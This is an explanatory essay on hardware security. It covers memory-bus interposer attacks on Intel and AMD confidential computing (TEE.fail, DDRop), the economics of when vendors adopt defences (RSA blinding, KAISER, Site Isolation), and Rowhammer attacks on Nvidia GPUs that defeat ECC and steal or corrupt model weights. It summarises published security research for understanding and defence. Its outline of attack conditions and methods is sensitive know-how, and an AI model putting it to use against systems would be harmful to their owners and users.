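WireTap, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without changing it. The researchers built their interposer from second-hand electronics, slowed the memory enough to record its traffic, and used the repeating ciphertext to recover a machine's SGX attestation key. Recovering the key took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. WireTap and Battering RAM both worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

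*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), from the WireTap researchers, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers report that a hobbyist could build the equipment for under $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and outdated measuring instruments. They recovered the key an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys, and could then sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. The machine had Intel's fully trusted status, "UpToDate". They also extracted signing keys from constant-time code inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. Those processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from malicious software, but it does not stop a probe on the memory module from reading it.

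The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, though it did not break into the GPU itself. Customers usually check two proofs, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the first, then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this on Dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX, with two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without enclave protection. Anyone who sent model weights or a prompt to such a machine would have seen two valid proofs, and the attacker could have read the data.

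### The vendors' replies and the researchers' answer

Intel replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks, and pointed to the 2021 paper. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. When TEE.fail followed, Intel maintained that position in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

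Chuang and colleagues accept that the vendors had declared physical attacks out of scope. They object that the vendors assume the operator will keep the machine physically safe, while many applications use server enclaves precisely so that they don't have to trust the operator. The clearest examples are blockchain networks that let anyone join from any location with a valid attestation. One of them, Secret, keeps its users' contracts confidential with a single master key that all its validating machines share, and the researchers obtained that key by attacking one machine.

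Intel's descriptions have encouraged this use. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, on Intel's website, Valamehr (2026) writes that such technologies aim to protect sensitive work even against "malicious insiders". Kodalapura, also writing for Intel, lists "simple physical attack protection such as memory probing" among the objectives of TDX. Intel could answer that an insider may have only software access, or that TEE.fail is not simple. The second answer is hard to defend because a hobbyist can build the equipment.

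The vendors are right about what their technical documents promised, but many customers thought they were buying broader protection, as the researchers say. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and fears other customers or malicious software loses little from these attacks, because they require physical access to the machine. An AI developer who wants to keep weights from the company that hosts them has much less protection than the word "enclave" suggests, because the scope statement excludes one of the main attackers that developer faces.

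The equipment costs also show how a threat model can go out of date. An attack that needs $170,000 of laboratory equipment is easier to dismiss than one that needs $1,000 or 50 euros. The cost fell by a factor of more than 100, but Intel did not change the scope it had set in 2021.

### What had changed by December 2026

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that updating the internal code of processors already in use cannot change their memory encryption. Restoring the tree would therefore require new chips, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

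Intel does offer a partial defence on its more recent server processors, an optional mode that brings back the integrity check without the counters. It stores a code of 28 or 29 bits with each 64 bytes of data, in space that ECC would otherwise use. This takes no extra memory or bandwidth but leaves the machine less able to repair ordinary memory errors. Intel recommends the mode against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. Its technical paper, first released in November 2025 and revised in April 2026, still lists no replay protection against physical attackers in either mode:

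| What an attacker with physical access does | Early SGX | Server default | Server with integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the ciphertext once | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Watches the ciphertext change | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Alters data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Puts old data back | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

In September 2026, another attack exploited the weakness in the last row. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a DDR5 interposer that silently discards writes, so the processor goes on reading old data. The paper compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates, whose owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing. On TDX, the researchers used the device to switch a protected virtual machine into a debugging mode and to forge attestation reports. Unlike the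 TEE.fail equipment, it runs at the memory's full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. It costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that the effect on AMD was more limited. Both vendors again replied that the attack fell outside their threat models.

Most of the other changes concern who controls the machine. Ordinary attestation shows what a processor is running but not where it is or who manages it. Intel now has a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a server's owner signs a certificate for that particular machine. AMD has a comparable key for registered cloud companies. Sakurai's TEE Anchor serves the same purpose on both vendors' chips and adds about 5 milliseconds to each check.

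Such schemes are cheap, and they stop an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre. But TEE Anchor's own threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines, so the customer must again trust the operator, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

AMD has gone further with a different product, its Versal chips, which are used in defence systems and network equipment, among other things. In November 2026 it announced versions with a second layer of silicon that detects physical tampering, with samples due in the second half of 2027. Two months before the announcement, it had called an optical attack on an older family of programmable chips "outside the threat model", according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. AMD sells the protected chips alongside standard ones with the same computing resources,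 so only customers who want the defence have to pay for it. It has announced nothing similar for its server processors.

### What a certificate covers

Attestation is a kind of certificate, and it doesn't cover attacks that the threat model excludes. The "UpToDate" status means that a machine has the security updates Intel requires. Intel treats interposer attacks as out of scope and can't fix them with an update, so it requires no update for them, and a vulnerable machine keeps its status.

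Certification can leave the same kind of gap. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has a section on "non-invasive" attacks, which means side channels, but it leaves the tests to a supporting document from NIST, the US standards agency. When NIST issued that document in 2020, it had not approved any tests. Until it does, its guidance lets manufacturers describe their side-channel defences under "mitigation of other attacks". Under those rules, a module could earn a certificate without any laboratory measuring its side-channel leakage.

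Smart cards face a stricter examination, because a bank has to assume that the person holding the card may be the attacker. Under the Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, laboratories try power analysis and fault attacks on the chip. They score each successful attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it required, and the chip fails if any attack is too easy. A server enclave whose customer distrusts the operator faces much the same threat, since the possible attacker has physical access to the hardware. If laboratories scored enclaves this way, cheaper interposers would count against the processor, even if its manufacturer had declared such attacks out of scope.

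## What changes when an attack is published

A published attack gives a company better figures for deciding whether to keep waiting, and sometimes a deadline for that decision. It doesn't force the company to act. Intel and AMD kept interposer attacks outside their threat models even after researchers had published several.

### What a demonstration adds to a warning

In the one-year comparison, waiting is cheaper when the overhead *c* is larger than *p*(*L* + *R*), where *p* is the chance of a practical attack, *L* the loss before a fix is in place and *R* the cost of a retrofit. A demonstration affects *p* most directly, because it proves that the attack can work. For example, researchers had long speculated that a program could leak secrets through conflicts between the banks of a processor's cache, the sections that let it serve several requests at once. Yarom, Genkin and Heninger gave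 the first practical demonstration in *CacheBleed*. The developers of the OpenSSL software library had carefully written its code for RSA, a common encryption method, to run in constant time, but the attack recovered 4,096-bit keys after observing only 16,000 operations with the secret key.

A designer can also use the figure of 16,000 to estimate what the attack requires, and therefore how many people could carry it out. Warnings rarely include such a number.

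A working attack also lets designers test proposed defences. The formula assumes that the defence works, but without an attack to test it against, a designer can easily spend money on a defence that doesn't. Random delays, for example, are a tempting defence against timing attacks. Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), considered a system that an attacker could break with 1,000 timings. Random delays that vary by about a second would raise that to 10 million, which he did not consider a safe margin, and would make each operation take several seconds longer.

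Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor about a flaw privately and publishing after an agreed delay. This gives the vendor a deadline. After publication, other people can copy the attack, so *p* rises whether or not the defence is ready. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* uses an economic model in which the length of the delay is a policy choice that affects both how fast a vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is.

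Bad publicity can increase a company's share of *L* by leading customers to sue or leave. In the earlier example, a company left out a $10 million defence because its customers would have borne four-fifths of the $250 million in losses. With a 5% chance of attack and a $50 million retrofit, the defence would break even if the company's share rose to $150 million, because 5% of the combined $200 million is $10 million.

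### Products already on sale

A demonstration can change a company's next product and leave the current one as it is. Take the same figures, but suppose that the company bears the whole loss:

- For a new design, the defence costs $10 million and waiting costs *p* × $300 million. The company should add the defence if *p* is above 3.3%.
- For a product already on sale, acting now costs $60 million, because the company pays for the retrofit as well as the overhead. It should act only if *p* is above 20%.

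If a published attack raises the company's estimate from 2% to 10%, it should redesign the next product and leave the old one alone. The 20% threshold for a retrofit is somewhat too high, since a retrofit keeps protecting the product after the first year. But if the defence is already in the product and only switched off, a retrofit costs almost nothing and the threshold falls to 4%, so a demonstration should have the most effect on defences already built.

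### How quickly vendors and their customers respond

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues followed software flaws over time and compared how likely vendors were to release a patch before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch.

That result depends on statistical adjustment. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that the team had shared. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than those only the vendor knew about, which is the opposite pattern. The blog suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. This is plausible, and Arora and colleagues had to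 adjust for this kind of difference. But nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random, so the figure of two and a half is an estimate, not an experimental result.

A patch gives no protection until customers install it. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed 891 web servers after OpenSSL's developers announced a flaw on 30 July 2002 that let an attacker take over a server. He found the servers by searching Google for random dictionary words, then regularly sent each one a harmless message that was one byte too long. Only unrepaired servers accepted it.

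Patches were available at once and did not slow servers down. After a week, administrators had fixed 23% of the servers. After about three weeks, repairs had almost stopped. On 13 September, when a worm (a program that spreads by itself) began to break into servers through the flaw, almost 60% were still vulnerable. A second wave of repairs followed, which Rescorla estimated would level off with about 32% still vulnerable. He concluded that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who act when they hear of a flaw, those who act when somebody exploits it, and those who never act.

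The worm very probably caused the second wave, since the curve had been nearly flat for weeks before it. Ignorance doesn't explain the delay well, because news of the worm travelled through the same channels as news of the flaw. The developers had known from the start that the flaw was exploitable, but the worm showed that somebody was exploiting it. Rescorla thinks many administrators were deliberately waiting for such evidence, and they had some reason to wait, because new patches can have faults of their own. OpenSSL's first repair let attackers crash a server, and its developers had to issue two more versions by 9 August.

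This was a single flaw, and some of the servers had the same owner. One hosting company fixed none of its servers until the worm appeared and then fixed them all. Both studies also concern software, where a vendor can distribute a repair in hours and a customer can install it in minutes. Hardware takes longer to change, so these response times are probably close to the best a hardware designer could hope for.

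### RSA blinding: seven years as an option

An RSA server decrypts a message, which is a number, by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a large public number. The time this takes depends slightly on the message and the secret power. Kocher showed in 1996 that an attacker who times many such operations can work out the whole secret power. In the same paper, he described a defence called blinding, which disguises the message before this calculation and removes the disguise from the result.

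In a toy example, the public number is 33, the public power is 3 and the secret power is 7. The message 31 should decrypt to 4.

1. The server picks a random number, say 2, and raises it to the public power, which gives 8.
2. It multiplies the message by 8. The result is 248, which leaves a remainder of 17.
3. It raises 17 to the secret power, which leaves a remainder of 8.
4. It divides by the random number, 2, and gets 4.

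The attacker knows the message was 31, but the server did the slow step on 17 and will use a different number next time. The timings no longer match anything the attacker can predict. Kocher's version adds four multiplications, two of which the server can do in advance. A comparable operation he timed took about 352 multiplications, so the overhead was around 1%.

OpenSSL offered blinding, but most programs that used the library ran without it. *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) gives two reasons why people thought web servers were safe. A server does many things at once, which was expected to mask small differences in timing. Most servers also used a faster form of RSA that works separately with the two secret prime numbers behind the key, and Kocher's main attack failed against it. Kocher had called attacks on that form "currently theoretical". Brumley also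 told OpenSSL's developers that there appeared to be no way to turn on blinding from the part of the library that web servers used.

Brumley and Boneh found that the faster form had its own leak, because decryption time changes abruptly as the number sent to the server passes one of the secret primes. They could send chosen numbers and time the replies to tell whether a guess was too high or too low, and so find the prime one binary digit at a time. Once they had half the digits, a known algorithm supplied the rest. A typical attack on a 1,024-bit key took about 1.4 million queries and two hours. The attack worked against a server half a mile away, across three routers.

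On 17 March 2003, OpenSSL's *Timing-based attacks on RSA keys* announced a patch that switched blinding on by default, with a performance impact of "a few percent". Other libraries changed as well. CERT/CC (2003), a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, had notified the developers of Crypto++ on 25 February, and they added blinding in version 5.1.

Brumley and Boneh then ran their attack against the new version of OpenSSL, and it failed. They would not have accepted that test alone as proof of safety. In another experiment, they had added to a test program six instructions that do nothing, and the timing difference for one digit of the key changed direction. A library could therefore resist the attack by accident and become vulnerable again after a minor update. They trusted blinding because it removes the link between the message and the timing, and the failed attack confirmed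 that OpenSSL had implemented it properly.

Even this small retrofit might cause unexplained errors in programs that do several things at once, according to a warning that one distributor of the patch put above Laurie's advisory, *Timing Attack on OpenSSL* (2003).

Some vendors had acted sooner. In January 1996, weeks after the first press reports of Kocher's work, Kaliski wrote in *Timing Attacks on Cryptosystems* that RSA Data Security was already building blinding into the next version of its commercial toolkit, BSAFE. By 2003, Mozilla's encryption library and most specialised encryption cards also had defences against timing attacks. These developers had read the same warning as everyone else and faced much the same overhead. RSA Data Security sold encryption, so it perhaps expected to bear more of the loss from a broken key than the volunteers behind a free library did.

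### KAISER: a defence built against a smaller leak

Each program has a map, called a page table, from the addresses it uses to places in physical memory. Linux used to include the kernel, the core of the operating system, in every program's map and mark it off limits. Corbet (2017), in *KAISER*, writes that there were solid performance reasons for this. When a program called the kernel, the processor could start running kernel code without changing maps. Corbet also writes that developers could ordinarily trust the processor to keep programs out.

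But the arrangement leaked some information. Linux places its kernel at a random address each time the computer starts, so that an attacker who has found a bug doesn't know where the kernel is. By 2017, several research teams had shown that a program could find the address by timing its attempts to access forbidden parts of the map. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria responded with KAISER, which gives each program two maps. The full map is used only while the kernel runs, and the other leaves out nearly all of the kernel.

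Gruss (2017), in *[RFC, PATCH] x86_64*, offered the code to Linux developers on 4 May 2017. One reviewer asked how it would stop the attacks and how it would affect performance. The team's paper, *KASLR is Dead* (2017), reports an overhead of 0.28%, but the researchers replied on the mailing list that figures below 1% applied only to very recent processors.

The overhead also depends on how often a program calls the kernel, because the processor has to change maps each time. *KAISER* (ttelford, 2017), a reader's comment on Corbet's article, repeats an estimate of a few hundred processor cycles per call. At 300 cycles per call, a program that makes 100,000 calls a second would lose 1% of a core running at 3 billion cycles a second, and one that makes a million would lose 10%.

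On 31 October 2017, the Intel engineer Hansen (2017) posted a reworked version. He wrote that it made the kernel's address harder to find but slowed down calls to the kernel, and that a feature of newer processors kept the overhead reasonable for many uses. Two weeks later, Corbet reported that the code was in its third revision and would probably enter Linux fairly soon. Some readers of his article were unconvinced, and the argument that followed was in effect about *p*. alkbyby (2017), in *KAISER*, objected that "in case" was not enough to justify "such a massive price". Another reader replied that people found serious kernel bugs every month or so, and that attackers needed the kernel's address to exploit them reliably.

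In early January 2018, researchers announced Meltdown, which let an ordinary program on most Intel processors read the kernel's memory. The processor briefly used forbidden data before blocking access, and the attacker could recover that data from traces in the cache. KAISER blocked the attack because it already removed almost all of the kernel from the program's memory map, leaving very little to read. Linux adopted it under the name page-table isolation. A patch distributed that month by Gentoo, a version of Linux, lets users set the isolation to "on", "off" or "auto", with "auto" as the default.

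Publication of the attack doesn't quite explain the defence, because Hansen's version and the rapid work on it came two months before the announcement. Google's security researchers had begun to report the processor flaws to Intel privately in June 2017. In his message, Hansen mentions only the leak of kernel addresses, so it doesn't show why Intel put an engineer on the project. A private demonstration may well have been the reason. In that case the defence still followed the attack, but outsiders saw the defence first. The original Graz proposal of May 2017 and the research behind it came before Google's reports.

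### Site Isolation: an option one month before Spectre

Google's Chrome browser went through a similar change. Chrome had long run pages from different websites in the same process, a unit of running software with its own memory. Google's engineers spent years on Site Isolation, which gives each website a separate process, to limit the damage if an attacker took over a process through an ordinary software bug.

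Chrome 63 offered Site Isolation as an option in December 2017. It was not ready to be the default because the engineers still had known problems to fix. The following month, researchers announced Spectre, which could let code on a malicious web page read other data in the same process, such as a password from another site. Site Isolation keeps most of that data out of reach by running different sites in separate processes. In July 2018, Google announced that it had turned Site Isolation on for nearly all desktop users, and said it used 10% to 13% more memory in real use.

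Google might well have turned on Site Isolation eventually without Spectre, but it is hard to justify using 10% more of every user's memory to protect against a bug that somebody might find in the browser. Spectre exploits the processor, so even a browser with no bugs would have been vulnerable, which made the extra memory easier to justify.

### Whether the method has to be public

In all of these cases, researchers eventually published how their attacks worked, but a vendor may not need publication to act. If the private reports did lead Intel to work on KAISER, a demonstration changed the company's plans months before the public heard of the attack.

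Suppose a company finds a weakness in a widely used encryption method, announces that the weakness exists and keeps the details secret. The company has seen the attack, so it has good reason to switch to a safer method early. Other organisations have to decide whether to act on a result they can't examine.

Keeping an attack secret helps defenders because criminals can't copy a method they haven't seen. But it also prevents outside engineers from working out what the attack costs or testing a fix against it. That matters less if a replacement that the attack doesn't affect already exists. Otherwise, other researchers need the details to design one.

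### Whether the defence would have come anyway

An attack doesn't necessarily cause the defence that follows it. Site Isolation was already under way, so Spectre probably affected its release date more than the decision to build it. The same goes for Target's investment in chip cards after its breach. KAISER is harder to judge because of the private reports to Intel.

RSA blinding is the clearest case of a published attack leading to the use of a defence. OpenSSL's developers already had the code, its overhead had not changed, and their advisory cites the new attack as the reason for changing the default. Kocher had also published an attack in 1996, with measurements from a real computer, but it did not have the same effect. In 2003, Brumley and Boneh found that two libraries, libgcrypt and Cryptlib, still had no defence against timing attacks. The later attack was more persuasive because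 it worked over a network, on software people actually used, against servers they had thought were safe.

People also tend to remember the attacks that led to changes. They retell the story of Meltdown because Linux changed within days, but few would collect examples of attacks after which nothing happened. The US Signal Corps turned down Bell's modified teletypewriter equipment even after Bell's successful demonstration, and AMD planned no mitigations after TEE.fail. A complete remedy in both cases meant replacing or rebuilding equipment, whereas the developers of OpenSSL, Linux and Chrome could send users an update.

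A fair test would list attacks when they appear and record what each vendor did, including vendors that did nothing. Rescorla came close to this on a small scale, because he chose his 891 servers before the worm existed and couldn't drop those whose administrators ignored it. Even with a free patch and a worm breaking into servers, he expected about a third of them to stay vulnerable.

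## Bit flips in memory, from processors to GPUs

Turning on ECC on a workstation GPU takes one command and a restart, so it is about as easy to adopt as a software patch. Nvidia recommended turning it on in July 2025, after University of Toronto researchers used Rowhammer to flip bits on one of its cards. In August 2026, the same laboratory published an attack that works with ECC on. Makers of processor memory had gone through a similar sequence over the previous decade, and researchers had defeated ECC in processor memory as early as 2019.

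### How repeated reads flip a bit

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and to read a single bit, the memory must open, or activate, the whole row that contains it. Each section of the chip, known as a bank, can have only one row open at a time. Charge leaks out of the cells even when they are idle, so the memory regularly refreshes each row by restoring its charge. GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

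Opening a row also drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The next refresh normally restores it. But if a program opens the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose or gain enough charge to change from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1. The attacker never writes to the row that changes, so the usual controls on which program may write to which address don't help.

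The attack has become easier as manufacturers have made the cells smaller. *GPUHammer* cites earlier measurements in which flipping a bit took 139,000 activations in DDR3 (the generation that researchers attacked in 2014), about 10,000 in its successor DDR4, and 4,800 in one type of phone memory. On Nvidia's A6000, the Toronto team measured a minimum of 12,300. A bank on that card allows roughly 500,000 activations in one refresh period, so hammering one row takes about 2.5% of them. An attacker can use the rest to get past the memory's defences.

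### Refreshing the right rows in time

The most widely used defence is targeted row refresh (TRR). The memory chip keeps a short list of rows that programs have opened often and refreshes their neighbours early. It keeps the overhead low by doing this during refreshes that would happen anyway. Because the list is short, an attacker can open many decoy rows so that the row doing the damage never gets onto the list or soon drops off it.

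Refresh management gives the memory chip more time to refresh the rows at risk. The memory controller, the part of a processor that handles memory traffic, counts the activations in each bank and pauses ordinary traffic after a set number. Activations of decoy rows count too. But the chip still has to identify the rows at risk, and every pause delays programs waiting for data.

Per-row activation counting gives every row its own counter. When a count reaches the limit, the chip signals for a pause and refreshes the neighbours of that row. Decoys are useless against this, because there is no short list for them to overflow. The overhead is higher, since the chip has to store a counter for each row and update it every time the row opens.

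JEDEC, the memory makers' standards body, has standardised both methods for DDR5, but customers still couldn't rely on them. In 2025, *GPUHammer* reported no commercial system known to have adopted either. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, writes that the GDDR6 standard also includes refresh management, and that studies indicate DDR5 processors don't yet use it. Some graphics cards may be exceptions, as *GPUThor* mentions refresh management in some chips that use GDDR6X, a faster relative of GDDR6.

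### One, two and three flipped bits

ECC instead lets the flip happen and repairs the data afterwards. It adds check bits to each small block of data, called a word. The usual form corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two.

Suppose the memory has to store the number 11, which is 1011 in binary. It puts these four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word and fills the other four positions with check bits. It chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

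- Group A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- The whole word: all eight positions

The stored word is 0110 0110. When a program reads it, the ECC circuit counts the ones in each group again:

| Flipped positions | Word read | A | B | C | Whole word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110 0110 | even | even | even | even | Returns 11 |
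| 5 | 0110 1110 | odd | even | odd | odd | Repairs position 5 and returns 11 |
| 5 and 6 | 0110 1010 | odd | odd | even | even | Reports an error it can't repair |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0110 1000 | even | even | odd | odd | "Repairs" position 4 and returns 12 |

Groups A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 4, and the values of the odd groups add up to the position of a single flip. If position 5 flips, A and C are odd, and 1 + 4 = 5. With two flips, some groups are odd but the whole word is even. No single flip could cause this, so the circuit can detect the error but not locate it.

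Three flips leave only group C and the whole word with odd parity, as a single flip at position 4 would. The circuit therefore flips the bit at position 4, which was correct. Four bits are now wrong, the program receives 12 instead of 11, and the machine records a routine corrected error.

Nvidia doesn't disclose its error-correcting code, but the experiments in *GPUThor* suggest that Nvidia's workstation cards store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. That is 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card like the A6000.

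### Ten years of attacks on processor memory

Yoongu Kim and colleagues described Rowhammer bit flips in a 2014 paper, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. Within a year, two researchers showed on Google's Project Zero blog how to use the flips to take over a computer's operating system. Manufacturers built a defence called Target Row Refresh (TRR) into DDR4 memory, but they didn't publish how it worked, so customers couldn't judge how well it protected them.

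Researchers worked out how TRR worked by experiment. In 2020, the TRRespass attack overwhelmed the chips' lists with decoy rows. Two years later, Blacksmith opened the rows used to cause flips more often than the decoys and produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte. Other researchers have since flipped bits in DDR5. Secrecy may have delayed these attacks, but it also meant that researchers exposed the flaw in TRR only after the memory was already in people's computers.

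Researchers also defeated ECC, with the ECCploit attack on DDR3 memory in 2019 and ECC.fail on DDR4 servers in 2025. By the time anyone attacked a graphics card, research on processors had already described both ECC, the obvious remedy, and a way to defeat it.

### GPUHammer and Nvidia's first advice

Before 2025, a designer had some reason to think that graphics cards were safe from bit-flip attacks. Reading GPU memory takes about four times as long as reading a processor's memory, and GPU memory refreshes more often, so an attacker can activate a row fewer times between refreshes. An attacker also has to know which rows are neighbours, and Nvidia keeps the memory layout secret.

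The Toronto researchers worked out the memory's layout by timing reads, and ran many reads in parallel to make up for the memory's slowness. They attacked four memory banks on an A6000 GPU and caused eight bit flips, each in a different row, even though the memory had a defence that behaved like TRR.

Eight flips in 48 GB is a small number, but one is enough to ruin a neural network. Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, a five-bit exponent and a ten-bit fraction. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, far larger than the numbers around it.

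*GPUHammer* tested this on five image-recognition networks. One flip in the top exponent bit reduced their average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The best-performing network, ResNet50, fell from 80.26% to 0.08%. Flips in the fraction changed the average by only 0.02 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, each aimed at a different weight, but on average eight attempts destroyed almost all of the accuracy. The whole set took about half an hour.

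The attack worked only if the attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU and ECC was off. None of the eight bit flips fell in the right place to do the same damage to networks with 32-bit weights.

The researchers had told Nvidia about the attack in January 2025, and the company published its advice on 9 July. Nvidia stressed that the attack had succeeded on a card with System-Level ECC turned off, according to an extract in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. It told customers to make sure ECC was on across several generations of workstation and data-centre products, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports. AMD, whose cards also use GDDR6, pointed to ECC as well in a December 2025 notice, also titled *GPUHammer*.

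The advice fitted the evidence, because all eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC corrects. The circuitry was already on the card, so customers did not have to wait for a new chip. Using ECC took up some memory, reduced the rate at which the card can move data by up to 12%, and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

Even so, the Toronto team did not regard ECC as a permanent answer. On the *GPUHammer* website, they called the problem a hardware flaw that only a redesign of GDDR6 could remove. They also warned that future attacks might flip several bits at once and get past the ECC built into newer types of memory, much as ECCploit did with ECC on processors.

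Some customers couldn't follow the advice. For their 2026 work, the researchers rented three of their four test cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on.

### From damaged models to control of the machine

In 2026, three attacks named GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach showed that people with a GPU to themselves were also at risk. These users had seemed safe from the earlier GPUHammer attack, which needed a second user on the same card. *GPUBreach* suggests that they might have left ECC off for that reason.

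All three attack the GPU's page tables, the maps that control which parts of memory each program can reach. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, where they are as exposed to Rowhammer as any other data. The attacker gets the GPU to place one of the attacker's page tables in a row with a weak cell. A bit flip there changes an address in the table so that it points to another page table. The attacker can then edit that second table like ordinary data and use it to gain access to the rest of the GPU's memory.

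GPUBreach used this access to read secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library and to copy the weights of a language model. An attacker who can read memory directly doesn't need a slow side channel. GPUBreach also changed a single instruction in a mathematical library that networks depend on, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The attack didn't touch the weights, so an owner who checked them would have found no damage.

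An attack on the GPU can spread to the rest of the computer because the GPU can read and write main memory, though hardware called the IOMMU limits which parts it can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default in the computer's start-up settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach works even when it is on. It corrupts data that the GPU is allowed to change and that Nvidia's driver, which runs with high privileges on the main processor, uses without checking. This gives a program running under an ordinary account full control of the machine.

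Attackers could therefore now steal a model and compromise the computer, where before they could only break the model, while the overhead of ECC had not changed. The response was still muted. The team told Nvidia about GPUBreach in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

ECC still appeared to be enough. *GPUThor* says that turning it on protected against all four GPU attacks published by then, although Sims wrote that it could only slow GDDRHammer down. ECC worked because these attacks produced so few flips.

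### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

Earlier GPU attacks opened decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage, which wasted much of their effort. Blacksmith had shown in 2022 that an uneven mixture works far better on processors. It had not worked on GPUs because they merge repeated requests for the same data, so that many reads cause only one activation. In GPUThor, the Toronto team found how to avoid the merging and worked out when the memory's own defence acts. The number of flips rose enormously:

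| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

These figures come from the comparison in *GPUThor*. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer instead of about 95, but that is still far below GPUThor's figure.

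ECC can correct any number of flips as long as no two fall in the same word. The four banks the researchers tested on the A6000 together hold half a gigabyte, or about 33.5 million words of 16 bytes. If *n* flips land at random among these words, the expected number of pairs in the same word is about *n*² / (2 × 33.5 million), which grows with the square of the number of flips.

- At GPUBreach's rate, there would be about 22 flips in the four banks, and the chance of even one pair would be less than 1 in 100,000.
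- At GDDRHammer's rate, there would be about 379 flips, and the chance would be about 1 in 470.
- GPUThor produced about 57,000 flips, which should give about 49 pairs. The researchers found 53.

The attack didn't need to target particular words to defeat ECC. The number of pairs of flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so ECC went from looking entirely sufficient to failing regularly when the attack began producing more flips. Across all four cards, the researchers counted 387 double flips and two triple flips, with 306 of the doubles and both triples on the A5000.

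Engineers designed ECC for the rare, unrelated errors that worn cells and stray particles cause. An attacker can cause tens of thousands of errors, look for memory words where more than one occurs, and target those words again later. Turning ECC on in 2025 was still a good decision, because it had only small drawbacks and stopped every published GPU attack for the next 13 months. But it would have been a mistake to treat ECC as a lasting defence, since ECCploit had already defeated it on processors.

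### What happened with ECC on

All the flip counts in the table come from cards with ECC off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took over computers with all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers could test that only on the A6000, which they owned. The A5000 would probably fare worse, given how many double flips it produced.

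On the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it corrected wrongly. The detected errors came about once an hour. Each one stopped every program on the card and made the GPU unusable until a reset. *GPUThor* estimates that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day, given a typical repair time of 0.3 hours. A company training a model on the card would also lose any unsaved work in each crash.

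Nvidia's cards replace a memory row after an uncorrectable error, but each bank has only eight spare rows. After the ninth error in a bank, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. The researchers point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a new card at Nvidia's expense.

The researchers also took full control of the computer in two ways. One used a triple flip that ECC wrongly corrected, much as in the eight-bit example. ECC changed a fourth bit and reported a successful repair, so the program kept running and the attacker could go on to use the GPUBreach method, which works even with the IOMMU on.

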